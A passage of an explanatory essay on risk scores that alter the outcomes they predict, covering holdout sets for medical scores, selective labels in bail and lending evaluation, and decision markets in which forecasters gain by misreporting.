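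Developers who refitted the score to the patients in use would lower it to 30%. Doctors would then treat less, and 38% of patients would have a heart attack. A score of 38% would lead to a rate of about 35%, and so on, until the score reached the fixed point where

r = 0.5 − 0.4r,

which gives r ≈ 0.36. (Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues use the same 50% and 10% and mention 30% as a possible stable score. That would be right if a score of 30% were enough to prompt treatment at half intensity.)

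The stable score is accurate when people act on it, but about 36 in 100 patients have a heart attack, compared with 30 when the score was 50%. It also does not show the untreated risk. A patient would have the same stable score if their untreated risk were 39% and full treatment lowered it by only 10 percentage points. Without knowing how well the treatment works, nobody could tell which of the two patients has the higher untreated risk, either from their scores or from how often such patients have heart attacks.

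### Refitting the score on a holdout set

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose withholding the score from a random holdout set of patients, whose doctors treat them according to ordinary practice. Developers wait for the outcomes, fit a new score to these patients alone, and use it for other patients until the next update, when they draw a new holdout set. Because no score influenced the holdout patients' care, the new score estimates f, the risk under ordinary care.

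The main example is the ASPRE score, which estimates the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk but has slight risks itself, so doctors use the score to decide who should take it. If developers refitted ASPRE to all patients, women whom aspirin had protected would make their risk factors look harmless. With a holdout set, some women would get no score at their first scan, and their doctors would decide about aspirin without it.

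Developers can test the current score on the same women. Once the outcomes are known, they calculate the score each woman would have had and compare it with what happened to her. Random selection removes the case-mix gap, as it did for the oracle's erased answers. A score that is a fixed formula has no behaviour gap, because it always gives the same number for the same data. The influence gap remains, and in the heart-attack example it accounts for the whole difference between 50% and 30%.

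Patients who received a score but no treatment cannot replace a random holdout set, since doctors left many of them untreated because their scores were low. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) adds that monitoring only these patients can raise the rate of false alarms about a score that still works.

A risk score can influence outcomes even in a random holdout set. Doctors who see scores for most of their patients may learn which combinations of symptoms produce a high score and apply that knowledge to patients whose scores are withheld. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest that some doctors could see only patients with scores and others only patients without. They also argue that if the doctors' new habits last, developers can treat them as part of the ordinary change in medical practice that a new score has to reflect.

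### How many patients to hold out

Patients in the holdout set lose whatever benefit the score would have brought them, but a set that is too small produces a poor score for everyone else. Let N be the total number of patients and n the number in the holdout set. If k₁ is the expected cost per patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the expected cost per patient with a score fitted to n others, the total cost is

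k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

Cost can simply mean the number of people who develop the disease. Suppose that a perfect score would bring the cost per patient down to c, and that the extra cost of an imperfect one is a/n. The total is then lowest when

n = √(aN / (k₁ − c)).

A population four times as large needs a holdout set only twice as large, so the share of patients who go without a score shrinks as the population grows.

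For ASPRE, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues imagined a population of 5 million with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new score every five years, or about 400,000 pregnancies per score (N). They assumed that doctors would give aspirin to the 10% of women with the highest assessed risk. One method estimated that the score should be withheld from 10,271 women and another estimated 13,313, or about 3% of the total. The expected number of cases over five years was almost identical, at 8,172 and 8,164. These sizes are illustrative, because the original ASPRE data are not public and the researchers used synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves with more patients. They advise erring toward a set that is too large, because the harm from withholding the score from extra patients grows at most linearly, while the harm from a bad score can rise much faster.

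The paper estimates that 2.2% of women develop pre-eclampsia when doctors have no score. At that rate, withholding the score from the 10,271 women in the holdout set would lead to about 17 extra cases among them. The other women would have about 630 fewer cases than if nobody had a score. The paper also gives a slightly higher estimate, 2.35%, which would roughly double both numbers.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also prove how excess harm grows with the population size N. Excess harm is the harm beyond what would occur if every patient had a score exactly equal to f, and it has three main parts. Withholding scores from a holdout set of n patients at each update, with an interval of δ between updates, causes harm per year that grows as n/δ. The harm from fitting scores to limited data grows as N/n, and the harm from scores becoming outdated between updates grows as Nδ. If n grows as N^(1/3)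 and δ shrinks as N^(−1/3), all three parts grow as N^(2/3), so a population 1,000 times as large would have only 100 times the total excess harm. If developers instead never update the score, or refit it to patients whose treatment it has influenced, excess harm grows at least in proportion to N.

The N^(2/3) rate holds only if updates become more frequent as the population grows. If the interval between updates is fixed, the harm from outdated scores grows in proportion to N, even with a holdout set. The proof also assumes that risks change gradually, that patients are independent and arrive at a steady rate, and that the squared error of a newly fitted score falls in proportion to 1/n. More controversially, it assumes that the harm to patients is proportional to the squared difference between the score and f, which makes a score equal to f the best possible score for patients.

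### Whether f is the right target

A doctor deciding whether to add a treatment needs to know what will happen without it. The stable score of 36% in the heart-attack example prompts less treatment than the 50% score because it already includes the benefit of treatment the doctor has not yet given. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) assumes that people interpret a risk score as the risk under typical practice without the score. On that interpretation, f is the only correct number to report.

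Estimates of f also remain valid when doctors change how they respond to scores. In *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, Mishler and Dalmasso (2022) simulate lenders who use a predictor of which loan applicants will buy homes. The predictions are equally reliable for two groups during training. Lenders then approve more loans for applicants in the poorer group who were predicted not to buy homes, and many of them do buy homes. The predictions become less accurate for that group, although neither the applicants nor the predictor has changed. Mishler and Dalmasso therefore recommend predicting what would happen under a specified decision, such as no loan.

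That target differs slightly from f, which includes whatever doctors would do on their own judgement. If doctors without a score would have treated the heart-attack patients at half intensity, a score fitted to the holdout set would be 30%, not 50%. A doctor might mistake that 30% for the risk with no treatment, just as officials might misread a low forecast about a bank they would have rescued anyway.

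Knowing the untreated risk is also not enough to decide whom to treat. If treatment would lower one patient's risk from 50% to 10% but leave another's at 60%, a score based on untreated risk would rank the second patient higher, even though treatment would help only the first. *Actions Have Consequences* discusses the choice between curative and palliative care, which depends on the risk with treatment because palliative care is better for patients who would die even if doctors tried to cure them.

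Critics of accuracy as a standard conclude that hospitals should judge a score by what happens to patients when doctors use it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) supports this view with a hypothetical hospital that has been giving palliative radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer. Researchers build a model that accurately predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and the hospital now treats only patients with good predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients it would have helped.

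To put numbers on their example, suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with radiotherapy and 20% without. The model's predictions are 60% and 40%. A holdout set would confirm both exactly, because doctors would continue to treat everyone in it. Yet once the hospital follows the model and stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours, overall survival falls from 50% to 40%. The score equals f, which Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues assume is best for patients, but the patients would have done better without the score.

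A defender of f can reply that the score was right but the rule for using it was wrong. The hospital needed to know how much each patient would gain from radiotherapy, but used predicted survival instead. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) discusses prediction under intervention, which estimates a patient's outcome under a particular treatment. Estimates with and without radiotherapy for each tumour type would have shown whom to treat. But reliable estimates require data from randomised trials, or records detailed enough to account for why doctors treated some patients and not others.

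### What monitoring can detect

In the radiotherapy example, ordinary monitoring could make the harmful model look successful. Developers often measure how well a model separates patients by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. With the numbers above, the AUC rises from 0.60 before the model is introduced to 0.71 afterwards, because the patients with the worst predictions now do worse than before.

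A higher AUC can be a good or bad sign, depending on whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out the possibilities for a simple setting with two types of patient, in which doctors previously treated either everyone or no one and the mix of patients stays the same.

| Whom doctors treat under the model | Previous policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
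|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy model belongs in the last row. A model that prompts doctors to treat high-risk patients for the first time belongs in the first row, where successful treatment lowers the AUC by bringing these patients' risk closer to that of other patients. Real policies are seldom this simple, so the table cannot establish whether a given hospital's model is working, but it does show that a change in AUC can mean different things under different policies.

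Calibration is the agreement between stated risks and observed frequencies. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the same setting, a model that was calibrated on past patients can stay calibrated in use only if it changes no treatment or changes treatment only where this has no effect. Such a model is useless for treatment decisions. The 36% score is consistent with this result because it is calibrated only in use and would be wrong for patients without a score. Poor calibration after a model's introduction may therefore mean that the model is changing outcomes, but it doesn't show whether the changes are for the better.

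Balcarcel and colleagues describe how this could lead a hospital to abandon a useful model. A model flags a patient with sepsis as likely to develop low blood pressure within six hours, doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure holds. The warning looks like a false alarm in later records. The models that prompt the most effective treatment may therefore appear the least accurate, and doctors may stop trusting them. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest recording how often doctors follow a model's recommendations, because a fall in accuracy is more likely to indicate success when doctors act on the warnings.

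Self-fulfilling predictions cause the opposite problem, because they can hide mistakes permanently. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, consider coma patients whose doctors withdraw life support after predicting a poor outcome. The patient's death then conceals any error in the prediction. A holdout set would reveal such errors only if doctors who didn't see the score kept these patients on life support. If those doctors also withdrew it, the deaths in the holdout set would seem to confirm the score too.

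### Comparing patients with and without scores

A hospital can test whether a score helps patients by comparing average outcomes between a random group with scores and a random group without. The difference estimates the average of g − f. In the heart-attack example, the rate falls from 50% to 30%, so the score prevents 20 heart attacks per 100 patients. The test on withheld scores compares the score with f, and accuracy in use compares it with g, so neither measures the difference between f and g.

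The same response formula gives the results for other scores. All the patients in the following table have an untreated risk of 50%.

| Score | Error when withheld (percentage points) | Heart attacks per 100 scored patients | Error in use (percentage points) | Heart attacks prevented per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, but doctors ignore it | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 36% | 14 | 36 | 0 | 14 |
| 50% | 0 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
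| 80% | 30 | 18 | 62 | 32 |

The exaggerated score of 80% prevents the most heart attacks despite being the least accurate on both tests, while the score that doctors ignore is perfectly accurate on both and prevents no heart attacks. This doesn't by itself justify exaggerating, because more treatment also means more side effects and higher costs, which researchers would have to count in a trial. Doctors might also stop acting on the score if they noticed the exaggeration.

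In the 2023 preprint of their paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that randomly give some doctors or other carers access to a model and withhold it from others. They prefer this to comparing patients before and after a model's introduction, because other policies may change at the same time. They also criticise American and European regulators for planning to monitor medical AI mainly by its predictive performance. Chislett and colleagues mention a similar trial in Wales, where researchers introduced an emergency admission risk score into primary care in stages, in random order, and measured its effect on patients and on the use of services.

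Balcarcel and colleagues note that trials are expensive and can take several years, during which patients and treatments may change so much that the model needs refitting. A trial also tests the score, doctors and treatments together, so a disappointing result could mean that the score was inaccurate, that doctors ignored it, or that the available treatment did not work. A test on patients whose scores are withheld helps to separate these explanations because it measures only the score's accuracy.

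Chislett and colleagues wrote in 2024 that holdout sets, groups of patients whose scores are withheld, were not yet standard practice, but hospitals can obtain similar data by withholding a treatment. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) used a trial at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre, that randomly assigned 1,518 discharged patients to receive follow-up phone calls or not. The hospital wanted to know whether a newer model from the software company Epic predicted unplanned readmission within 30 days better than the LACE index it already used. Patients who received no calls provided a fair test because calls had not changed their risk of readmission. The trial withheld calls, not scores, so it tested how well risk without calls was predicted but did not measure how revealing the scores affects patients.

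Testing only on patients who received no calls leaves out the 58% who were in the group that did. Averaging the AUCs of the two groups would include them, but it can favour the wrong model. If a model gives its highest scores to the patients whom the calls help most, many of them will stay out of hospital and the model will look worse than it is. Chen and colleagues instead reweight the patients who received calls to resemble either patients who would have returned to hospital without a call or patients who would not have. They calculate the weights from estimates of each patient's risk without a call and of the effect of calling.

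The standard method needed more than 1,000 patients, 423 of whom had received no calls, to have an 80% chance of detecting the Epic model's modest advantage. The new method needed about 200 in total. It could therefore leave far fewer patients without an intervention, though the result depends on how well developers can estimate the weights. Chen and colleagues also note that a randomised trial lets a hospital keep its calling team at work, while pausing the calls for everyone might mean sending the team home.

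### The ethics of withholding a score

Doctors normally have a duty to use any information that would help a patient, but a holdout set deliberately withholds the score from some patients. Those patients might reasonably expect their doctor to calculate a score if one is available. Researchers can usually defend ordinary medical trials against such objections on the grounds of equipoise, which means that experts do not yet know which treatment is better. Chislett and colleagues argue that this defence is not available for an established score. If the score is known to help, patients without it are worse off, and if it does not help, there is no reason to use it. Equipoise can exist when a hospital first introduces a score, so a randomised comparison is easiest to justify then.

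Holdout sets can be defended on the grounds that the alternatives also harm patients. Without one, developers must either keep a score that is becoming outdated or refit it to data that the score itself has distorted, and either choice can expose the whole population to inaccurate scores. A holdout set limits the harm to a small group, whose members can still receive every treatment available to other patients. In the ASPRE calculation, that group had about 17 to 32 extra cases over five years. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how severe the disease is, and calculating the total harm cannot show whether it is fair to impose it on a few people for the benefit of the rest.

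Chislett and colleagues contrast withholding two scores, SPARRA and the Epic Sepsis Model. SPARRA, which Scottish GPs can consult, estimates a patient's risk of emergency hospital admission over the next year. Withholding it would probably do little harm, because the danger is rarely immediate and the score is one of many things a GP considers. The Epic Sepsis Model updates its estimate every 15 minutes for hospital patients who may be developing sepsis, and a missed warning could be fatal. Chislett and colleagues say that withholding its alerts would be a gross violation of research ethics, with or without consent. But an inaccurate score is also dangerous when its warnings can save lives, so the scores that are hardest to justify withholding are often the ones that most need testing on data unaffected by their use.

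Asking for consent respects patients' choices but brings back the case-mix gap, because volunteers differ from other people. Suppose half of all patients have a 50% risk and half have a 20% risk, for an average of 35%, and nothing in their records distinguishes the two groups. If 80% of the volunteers come from the low-risk group, a score fitted to them will be 26%, which is too low for the whole population. Balancing the volunteers by age and sex would not correct this, because the difference does not appear in the records. The Michigan trial avoided the problem because the university's ethics board classified the trial as quality improvement and waived consent.

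Hospitals can also withhold scores from whole clusters, such as clinics or regions, chosen at random. Every patient in a clinic then receives the same standard of care, and doctors treating the holdout set never see scores, so they cannot apply lessons from them to those patients. However, patients' care would depend on where they live. A few clusters may also be unrepresentative by chance. If the holdout set consists of two hospitals in unusually deprived areas, a score fitted there may be wrong elsewhere, and adding more patients from the same two hospitals would not correct it.

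## Bail predictions tested only on released defendants

A hospital with a holdout set chooses at random whose outcomes will test the score, but in American courts, judges have usually made that choice without meaning to. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home until the trial or waits in jail. A risk model can help by estimating how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. But nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court, so the records researchers use to test a model contain outcomes only for people whom a judge released, mostly because they seemed safe.

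Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) call this difficulty the selective labels problem. A label is the known outcome of a case, and here the judge's decision determines which cases have one. If the judges never saw the model's predictions, the predictions did not influence the released defendants' outcomes. But released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants, so the case-mix gap can be large.

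Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, with the same charge, age and number of past arrests. A judge releases 50 and jails 50 based on impressions not recorded in the data, such as how each defendant behaved in the courtroom. Five of the released defendants (10%) miss court, and 20 of the jailed defendants (40%) would have missed it if released. A model trained on the released defendants predicts a 10% risk for everyone with this record, which exactly matches the rate when it is tested on released defendants. If the court released all 100, 25 would miss court, not the 10 the model predicts.

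The expected Brier loss is 0.09 in the test and 0.21 over all 100 defendants. About 0.02 of the 0.21 comes from error in the prediction, and the rest comes from the difficulty of predicting the outcomes. Testing on more released defendants with this record would not reveal the problem, because it would only confirm the 10% more precisely.

Whether the error matters depends on how the court uses the prediction. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that a model trained this way estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), the probability of the outcome Y given the record X and a decision D to release, while the court may think it has P(Y | X), the probability given the record alone. The 10% figure is correct for the 50 released people, so it causes no problem if the judge keeps relying on courtroom impressions and releases the same people. But if the judge takes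 10% as the risk of anyone with this record and stops relying on impressions, the court will release people who fail 40% of the time.

### When judges know more than the data

If judges decided only on what the records contain, released and jailed defendants with identical records would be equally risky on average, and the model's 10% would hold for both groups. The model's average accuracy could still differ between released defendants and all defendants, because judges release people with some kinds of records more often than others. An evaluator could correct for that by giving more weight to released defendants with the kinds of records that usually lead to jail.

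Reweighting fails when judges act on information missing from the data, just as it fails when volunteers for a holdout set differ from other people in ways the records do not show. Mishler and Dalmasso describe the usual case, in which defendants who would reoffend if released are more likely to be in jail than defendants who would not. In the example, the judge jailed 20 of the 25 people who would have missed court (80%), but only 30 of the 75 who would have appeared (40%).

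*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* describes a second difficulty, which is that reweighting requires every kind of defendant to have a reasonable chance of release. The law may make some offenders ineligible for bail, and judges may agree so strongly about others that they release almost none of them. This is hard to avoid in bail data because judges choose whom to release by trying to predict the same outcome as the model. More accurate judges release fewer dangerous defendants, so fewer of them remain in the test data.

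### Comparing a lenient judge with a strict one

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which uses the fact that some judges release more people than others. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 100 randomly assigned cases. The lenient judge releases 90 defendants and the strict judge 80. The evaluator ranks the lenient judge's 90 by the model's predicted risk and removes the ten riskiest, as though the court had jailed them too. That leaves 80, the same number the strict judge released, and the evaluator knows what happened to all of them.

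| Who goes free | Released per 100 | Missed hearings |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge's choice | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge's choice | 80 | 14 |
| Lenient judge's choice, minus the model's ten riskiest | 80 | 11 |

With these invented numbers, the strict judge jails ten more people than the lenient one and prevents four missed hearings. Using the model to choose the ten extra people prevents seven. The comparison works even if both judges see things that aren't in the data, because it uses only outcomes that actually happened.

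This method requires the two judges to have similar cases. If the strict judge worked in a court that handled more serious charges, the 14 missed hearings might reflect riskier defendants, and the model would seem better than it was. Many cities assign judges by shift or rota, which researchers treat as nearly random. The method also requires large caseloads. With only 100 cases per judge, the difference between 14 and 11 has a standard error of nearly five, so it could easily be due to chance.

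Contraction cannot test predictions about people whom no judge releases, and it cannot simulate a court more lenient than the most lenient judge. It also does not test the model alone, because the lenient judge chose the first ten people to jail, possibly based on courtroom impressions, and the model chose only the next ten. The 11 missed hearings therefore result from both sets of choices. A model working alone might have released some of the first ten, and the data do not show whether those people would have missed their hearings.

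### Three-quarters of a million decisions in New York

The best-known use of this idea is a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, who had records of 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City. According to *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the US Bureau of Justice Assistance's digest of the study, they built a model to predict failure to appear in court, the only legal basis for pretrial release decisions in the city's non-felony cases. In their headline results, "crime" means failure to appear.

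Kleinberg and colleagues first compared stricter judges with more lenient ones, relying on the near-random assignment of cases. Had the stricter judges picked their additional detainees by predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction in crime while jailing 48.2% as many of them. Alternatively, they could have jailed the same number and reduced crime by 75.8% more. (The model in the table does about as well, since preventing seven missed hearings is 75% better than preventing four.)

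They then simulated a rule that ranks all defendants by predicted risk and jails the riskiest. The rule would reduce crime by 14.4% to 24.7% at the judges' existing jailing rate. If the city instead kept crime constant, it could jail 18.5% to 41.9% fewer people.

The lower figures are worst-case bounds, equivalent to assuming that every jailed defendant would offend if released. Near-random assignment makes it possible for a rule to do well even under this assumption. In the table, a court could keep the lenient judge's ten detainees in jail, as if they were certain to miss court, and still reduce missed hearings from 14 to 11 by choosing the other ten detainees better. The higher figures assume that jailed defendants are no riskier than released ones with similar records, which was false in the example of the 100 identical records. The 14.4% and 18.5% figures are therefore much better supported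 than the 24.7% and 41.9%.

### Objections to the New York results

A model can appear to beat judges because it is built for a simpler goal. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* notes that judges balance the risk that a defendant will flee or offend against risks to the defendant, who may be innocent. Kleinberg and colleagues could reply that New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight. They also reported that their simulated rule reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, and that a court could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities in jailing.

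The economist Ashesh Rambachan approached the objection differently, using the same number of New York decisions. According to Courthouse News, he found that the decisions of at least 32% of the city's judges were inconsistent with expected utility maximisation, meaning that they did not choose the best option on average by their own standards. A judge who cared more about the harm of jail than about missed hearings could still maximise expected utility, so different priorities are unlikely to explain these judges' decisions. The finding doesn't establish that the other judges decide well.

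Another objection is that detention can depend on whether a defendant can pay bail. The Bureau of Justice Assistance says that Kleinberg and colleagues, for simplicity, considered only release or detention and did not assess whether a judge should set bail or how much. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes detention as a two-step process in which the judge sets an amount and the defendant then pays it or stays in jail for lack of funds. Some people are therefore in jail because they are poor, though a judge might have considered them quite safe. Those who pay may have an extra reason to return to court, so their record of appearing may not show what they would have done if released without bail.

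The simulation also does not cover courts where judges can override the model's recommendations, as they usually can and often do. If judges override mainly because of useful courtroom impressions, the court might do better than the simulated rule, but misleading impressions might leave it doing no better than before. Historical records cannot show which would happen, because the judges in those records had not seen the model's predictions.

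### Scores that judges actually see

There is far less evidence from scores in use. Much of the debate about American pretrial scores has been about their accuracy and fairness, and few researchers have examined how the scores affect judges' decisions.

New York City has its own release tool, which assigns up to 25 points based on eight factors. *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial* reports how often its developers expected it to advise unconditional release: in 90.7% of cases with a white defendant, 89.7% with a Hispanic defendant and 86.7% with a Black defendant. These are shares of recommendations, so they don't measure how many people judges released or how many returned to court.

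The tool's history shows how quickly the cases in use can change. In April 2019, while researchers were still developing it, the state legislature barred judges from setting bail for almost all misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies and required them to release those defendants, though legislators later reversed parts of the law. The researchers had to check whether the tool still predicted accurately and, after slight adjustments, concluded that it did. When a law requires judges to release everyone facing a particular charge, their impressions no longer determine whose outcomes appear in the data. Researchers could then test predictions on people whom judges used to jail, which earlier records did not allow, but only for the charges that the law covers.

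Once judges act on a score, it can look wrong for the same reason as the heart-attack score, because jail, like treatment, prevents the predicted outcome. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 100 defendants each have a 40% risk of failing to appear if released. If the court releases them all, about 40 fail to appear. If judges respond to the score by jailing 75, only about ten of the 100 fail to appear, and the prediction looks four times too high. Counting only the 25 released defendants gives the right rate if the judges chose them at random, but judges try not to choose at random, so this comparison also has the selective labels problem.

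Mishler and Dalmasso's remedy, predicting the outcome under a specified decision, works better for bail than in many medical cases. Whether a defendant would appear if released has an answer even when the judge jails them, and the score is unlikely to change that answer if the defendant never sees it. The score still has some influence if judges attach stricter conditions, such as supervision, when they release people with high scores. Otherwise, the main difficulty is that nobody can observe whether jailed defendants would have appeared.

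### Bounds and guesses for jailed defendants

Without assumptions about the 50 jailed defendants, the evaluator of the 100 identical records can establish only that between 5% and 55% would fail to appear if the court released everyone. The lower figure counts the five released defendants who failed to appear, and the upper figure adds all 50 who were jailed. Assumptions can narrow this range. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops bounds on a model's performance when selection depends on factors missing from the data, using explicit limits on how much those factors can matter.

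An evaluator might assume, for instance, that jailed defendants are between one and five times as risky as released ones with the same record. The overall failure rate must then lie between 10% and 30%, and the model's Brier loss between 0.09 and 0.25. The true values, 25% and 0.21, fall inside these ranges. But the evaluator chose the factor of five by judgement, and a factor of three would have put the failure rate between 10% and 20%, which excludes the true 25%.

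Differences between judges can supply some of the missing information about jailed defendants. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, use the near-random assignment of New York judges to estimate average misconduct risk among all defendants of each race, including those in jail. The contraction table roughly illustrates how this can work. Missed hearings rise from 14 to 18 per 100 cases as releases rise from 80 to 90, so a straight line gives 22 if the court releases everyone. The estimate would be wrong if risk rises faster among the last ten defendants, whom even a lenient judge thought dangerous. If seven of them would miss court, the total is 25. The estimate depends less on the shape of the line when some judges already release nearly everyone.

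*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes contraction as heuristic and analyses the problem formally, using the judge as an instrumental variable. An instrumental variable here must change who is released and affect the outcome in no other way. The second condition can fail even when cases are assigned to judges at random. If strict judges also order closer supervision for the people they release, that supervision may affect whether defendants appear in court, so comparing judges no longer isolates the effect of releasing more people.

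Other methods fill in the missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* describes a proposal by De-Arteaga and colleagues to use agreement between decision-makers. If several of them would consistently refuse a case, the method records a bad outcome for it. This is sensible where unanimous experts are nearly always right. But if all judges wrongly refuse to release the same kind of defendant, the method would add their mistake to the training data, and no such defendant would be released to reveal it.

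Steging (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, used Pennsylvania court records and three machine-learning models to compare five ways of handling defendants denied bail, whose outcomes if released are unknown. All five affected the models' predictions, sometimes more than the choice of model did. Each relied on assumptions that nobody can verify from the records. A developer who reports a bail model's accuracy has therefore made a choice about these defendants that can affect its predictions, even if the choice was to leave them out.

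### A lender that accepted applicants at random

Lenders have the same problem with the applicants they reject, but a lender can get the missing data by making loans it would otherwise refuse and accepting any losses. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses records from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had accepted 39,579 applicants with the help of a scoring model and rejected 18,047. It had also granted loans to 1,967 applicants without scoring them, to obtain a sample of all applicants.

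Of the applicants Monedo accepted after scoring, 39% fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 66% of the random sample. The test led to about 1,300 bad loans, some 530 more than the same number of customers accepted after scoring would have produced. A court would find a similar test much harder to justify, because it would have to release people its judges believed were dangerous.

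Kozodoi and colleagues trained scoring models on accepted applicants, estimated the models' performance in several ways and compared the estimates with results on the random sample. The table gives the typical size (root mean square) of the errors in these estimates.

| Measure | Accepted applicants only | Accepted applicants, reweighted | Bayesian evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.123 | 0.128 | 0.011 |
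| Brier loss | 0.031 | 0.035 | 0.007 |
| Share of bad loans among those the model would accept | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.013 |

An error of 0.123 in the AUC is large, given that the models scored about 0.80 on the random sample and guessing would score 0.5. Kozodoi and colleagues describe estimates from accepted applicants as overoptimistic, but the table shows only the size of the errors, and the direction of an AUC error is not obvious in general. Removing the plainly risky applicants leaves a group that is harder to rank, which can make a model look worse than it is.

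In their simulation, a lender accepted applicants, observed who repaid and retrained its model on them, for 500 rounds. Tests on accepted applicants suggested that about 1% of the loans the model would approve would go bad, but the true figure was about 21%. The model improved as the lender collected more data, but its share of bad loans was still, on average, six percentage points higher than that of a model trained on all applicants.

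Bayesian evaluation, the method that Kozodoi and colleagues propose, keeps rejected applicants in the test. The evaluator draws an imaginary outcome for each one, using the probability of default from an earlier scoring model. The evaluator then calculates the performance of the model being tested on the real and imaginary outcomes together, and averages the results over many draws. In the simulation, the method removed about 54% of the error in the predicted share of bad loans. It still beat tests on accepted applicants alone when the earlier model's probabilities were poor.

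A model trained as though every rejected applicant had defaulted had an AUC of 0.67 on the random sample, compared with 0.80 for a model trained without them. Such a pessimistic assumption can give a valid bound on performance, as in New York, but a model trained on it can learn to repeat the lender's past rejections.

Monedo's approvals were fully automated, so they probably depended mostly on recorded information, which makes the problem easier than it is with judges. Kozodoi and colleagues also simulated a lender that overrode some of the model's decisions based on a feature hidden from the model. Bayesian evaluation then became less accurate, though it was still better than ignoring rejected applicants. Bayesian evaluation would make no difference for the 100 defendants with identical records. An earlier model trained on released defendants would assign the jailed ones a 10% risk, the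 imaginary outcomes would match that risk, and the 10% would again appear correct. A court that released ten of the 50 jailed defendants at random could expect about four of them to miss their hearings, and would then have some evidence that the 10% was wrong.

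## Decision markets that sometimes act at random

Anyone who chooses between actions sees only the outcome of the action they take. A court finds out whether a defendant would return only if a judge releases that defendant, and a manager who hires one of two developers never learns how the other would have done. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, credit the economist Robin Hanson with proposing decision markets as a way to choose. In a decision market, forecasters predict the outcome of each available action. The decision maker reads the predictions, takes one action, and pays the forecasters for their accuracy about that action. Hanson suggested cancelling all bets on the other actions, because nobody can observe their outcomes.

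Cancelling those bets seems fair, but it means that forecasters can influence which of their own forecasts receive a score.

### When a false forecast earns more

Othman and Sandholm described the problem in 2010 with an example that Rubi Hudson retells in *Joint Scoring Rules*. A decision maker takes whichever of two actions has the higher forecast chance of success. The better action succeeds with probability 0.5 and the worse with probability 0.25, and a forecaster knows both numbers. Her reward is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to the outcome that occurs, which is a strictly proper scoring rule. If she is honest, the decision maker takes the better action and her expected reward is

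0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.693.

If she instead gives the better action a 0.2 chance and stays honest about the worse one, the decision maker takes the worse action. Her expected reward rises to

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562.

She gains because the outcome of the worse action is easier to predict. She would have the same incentive under the Brier loss, since an honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.25 for the better action and 0.19 for the worse. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve this problem if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best.

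Her record would look perfect, because every forecast she receives a score for is 25%, and the action succeeds 25% of the time. Her false forecast is about an action that nobody takes, so no outcome contradicts it.

Hudson gives a medical example in which a patient has a 90% risk of dying with ordinary care and a 20% risk with extra care. The expected Brier loss of an honest forecast is 0.09 with ordinary care and 0.16 with extra care. A forecaster who wants the best score will therefore claim that extra care would raise the risk above 90%. If the hospital believes this, it withholds the care that would probably have saved the patient.

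Chen, Kash and colleagues show in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that a market with many forecasters has a related problem. Such a market keeps a current forecast for each action and pays each forecaster for improving on the previous one. Suppose a manager is choosing between developers A and B, and the market gives A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and B an 80% chance. A forecaster believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If she reports this, the manager hires B and she earns nothing, because she improved only the forecast for A, who wasn't hired. If she reports 70% for A but lowers the forecast for B below that, the manager hires A and she can expect a reward, although the project is less likely to finish on time. A later forecaster might correct the figure for B, but if she forecasts last, nobody can.

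### Dividing the score by the chance of the action

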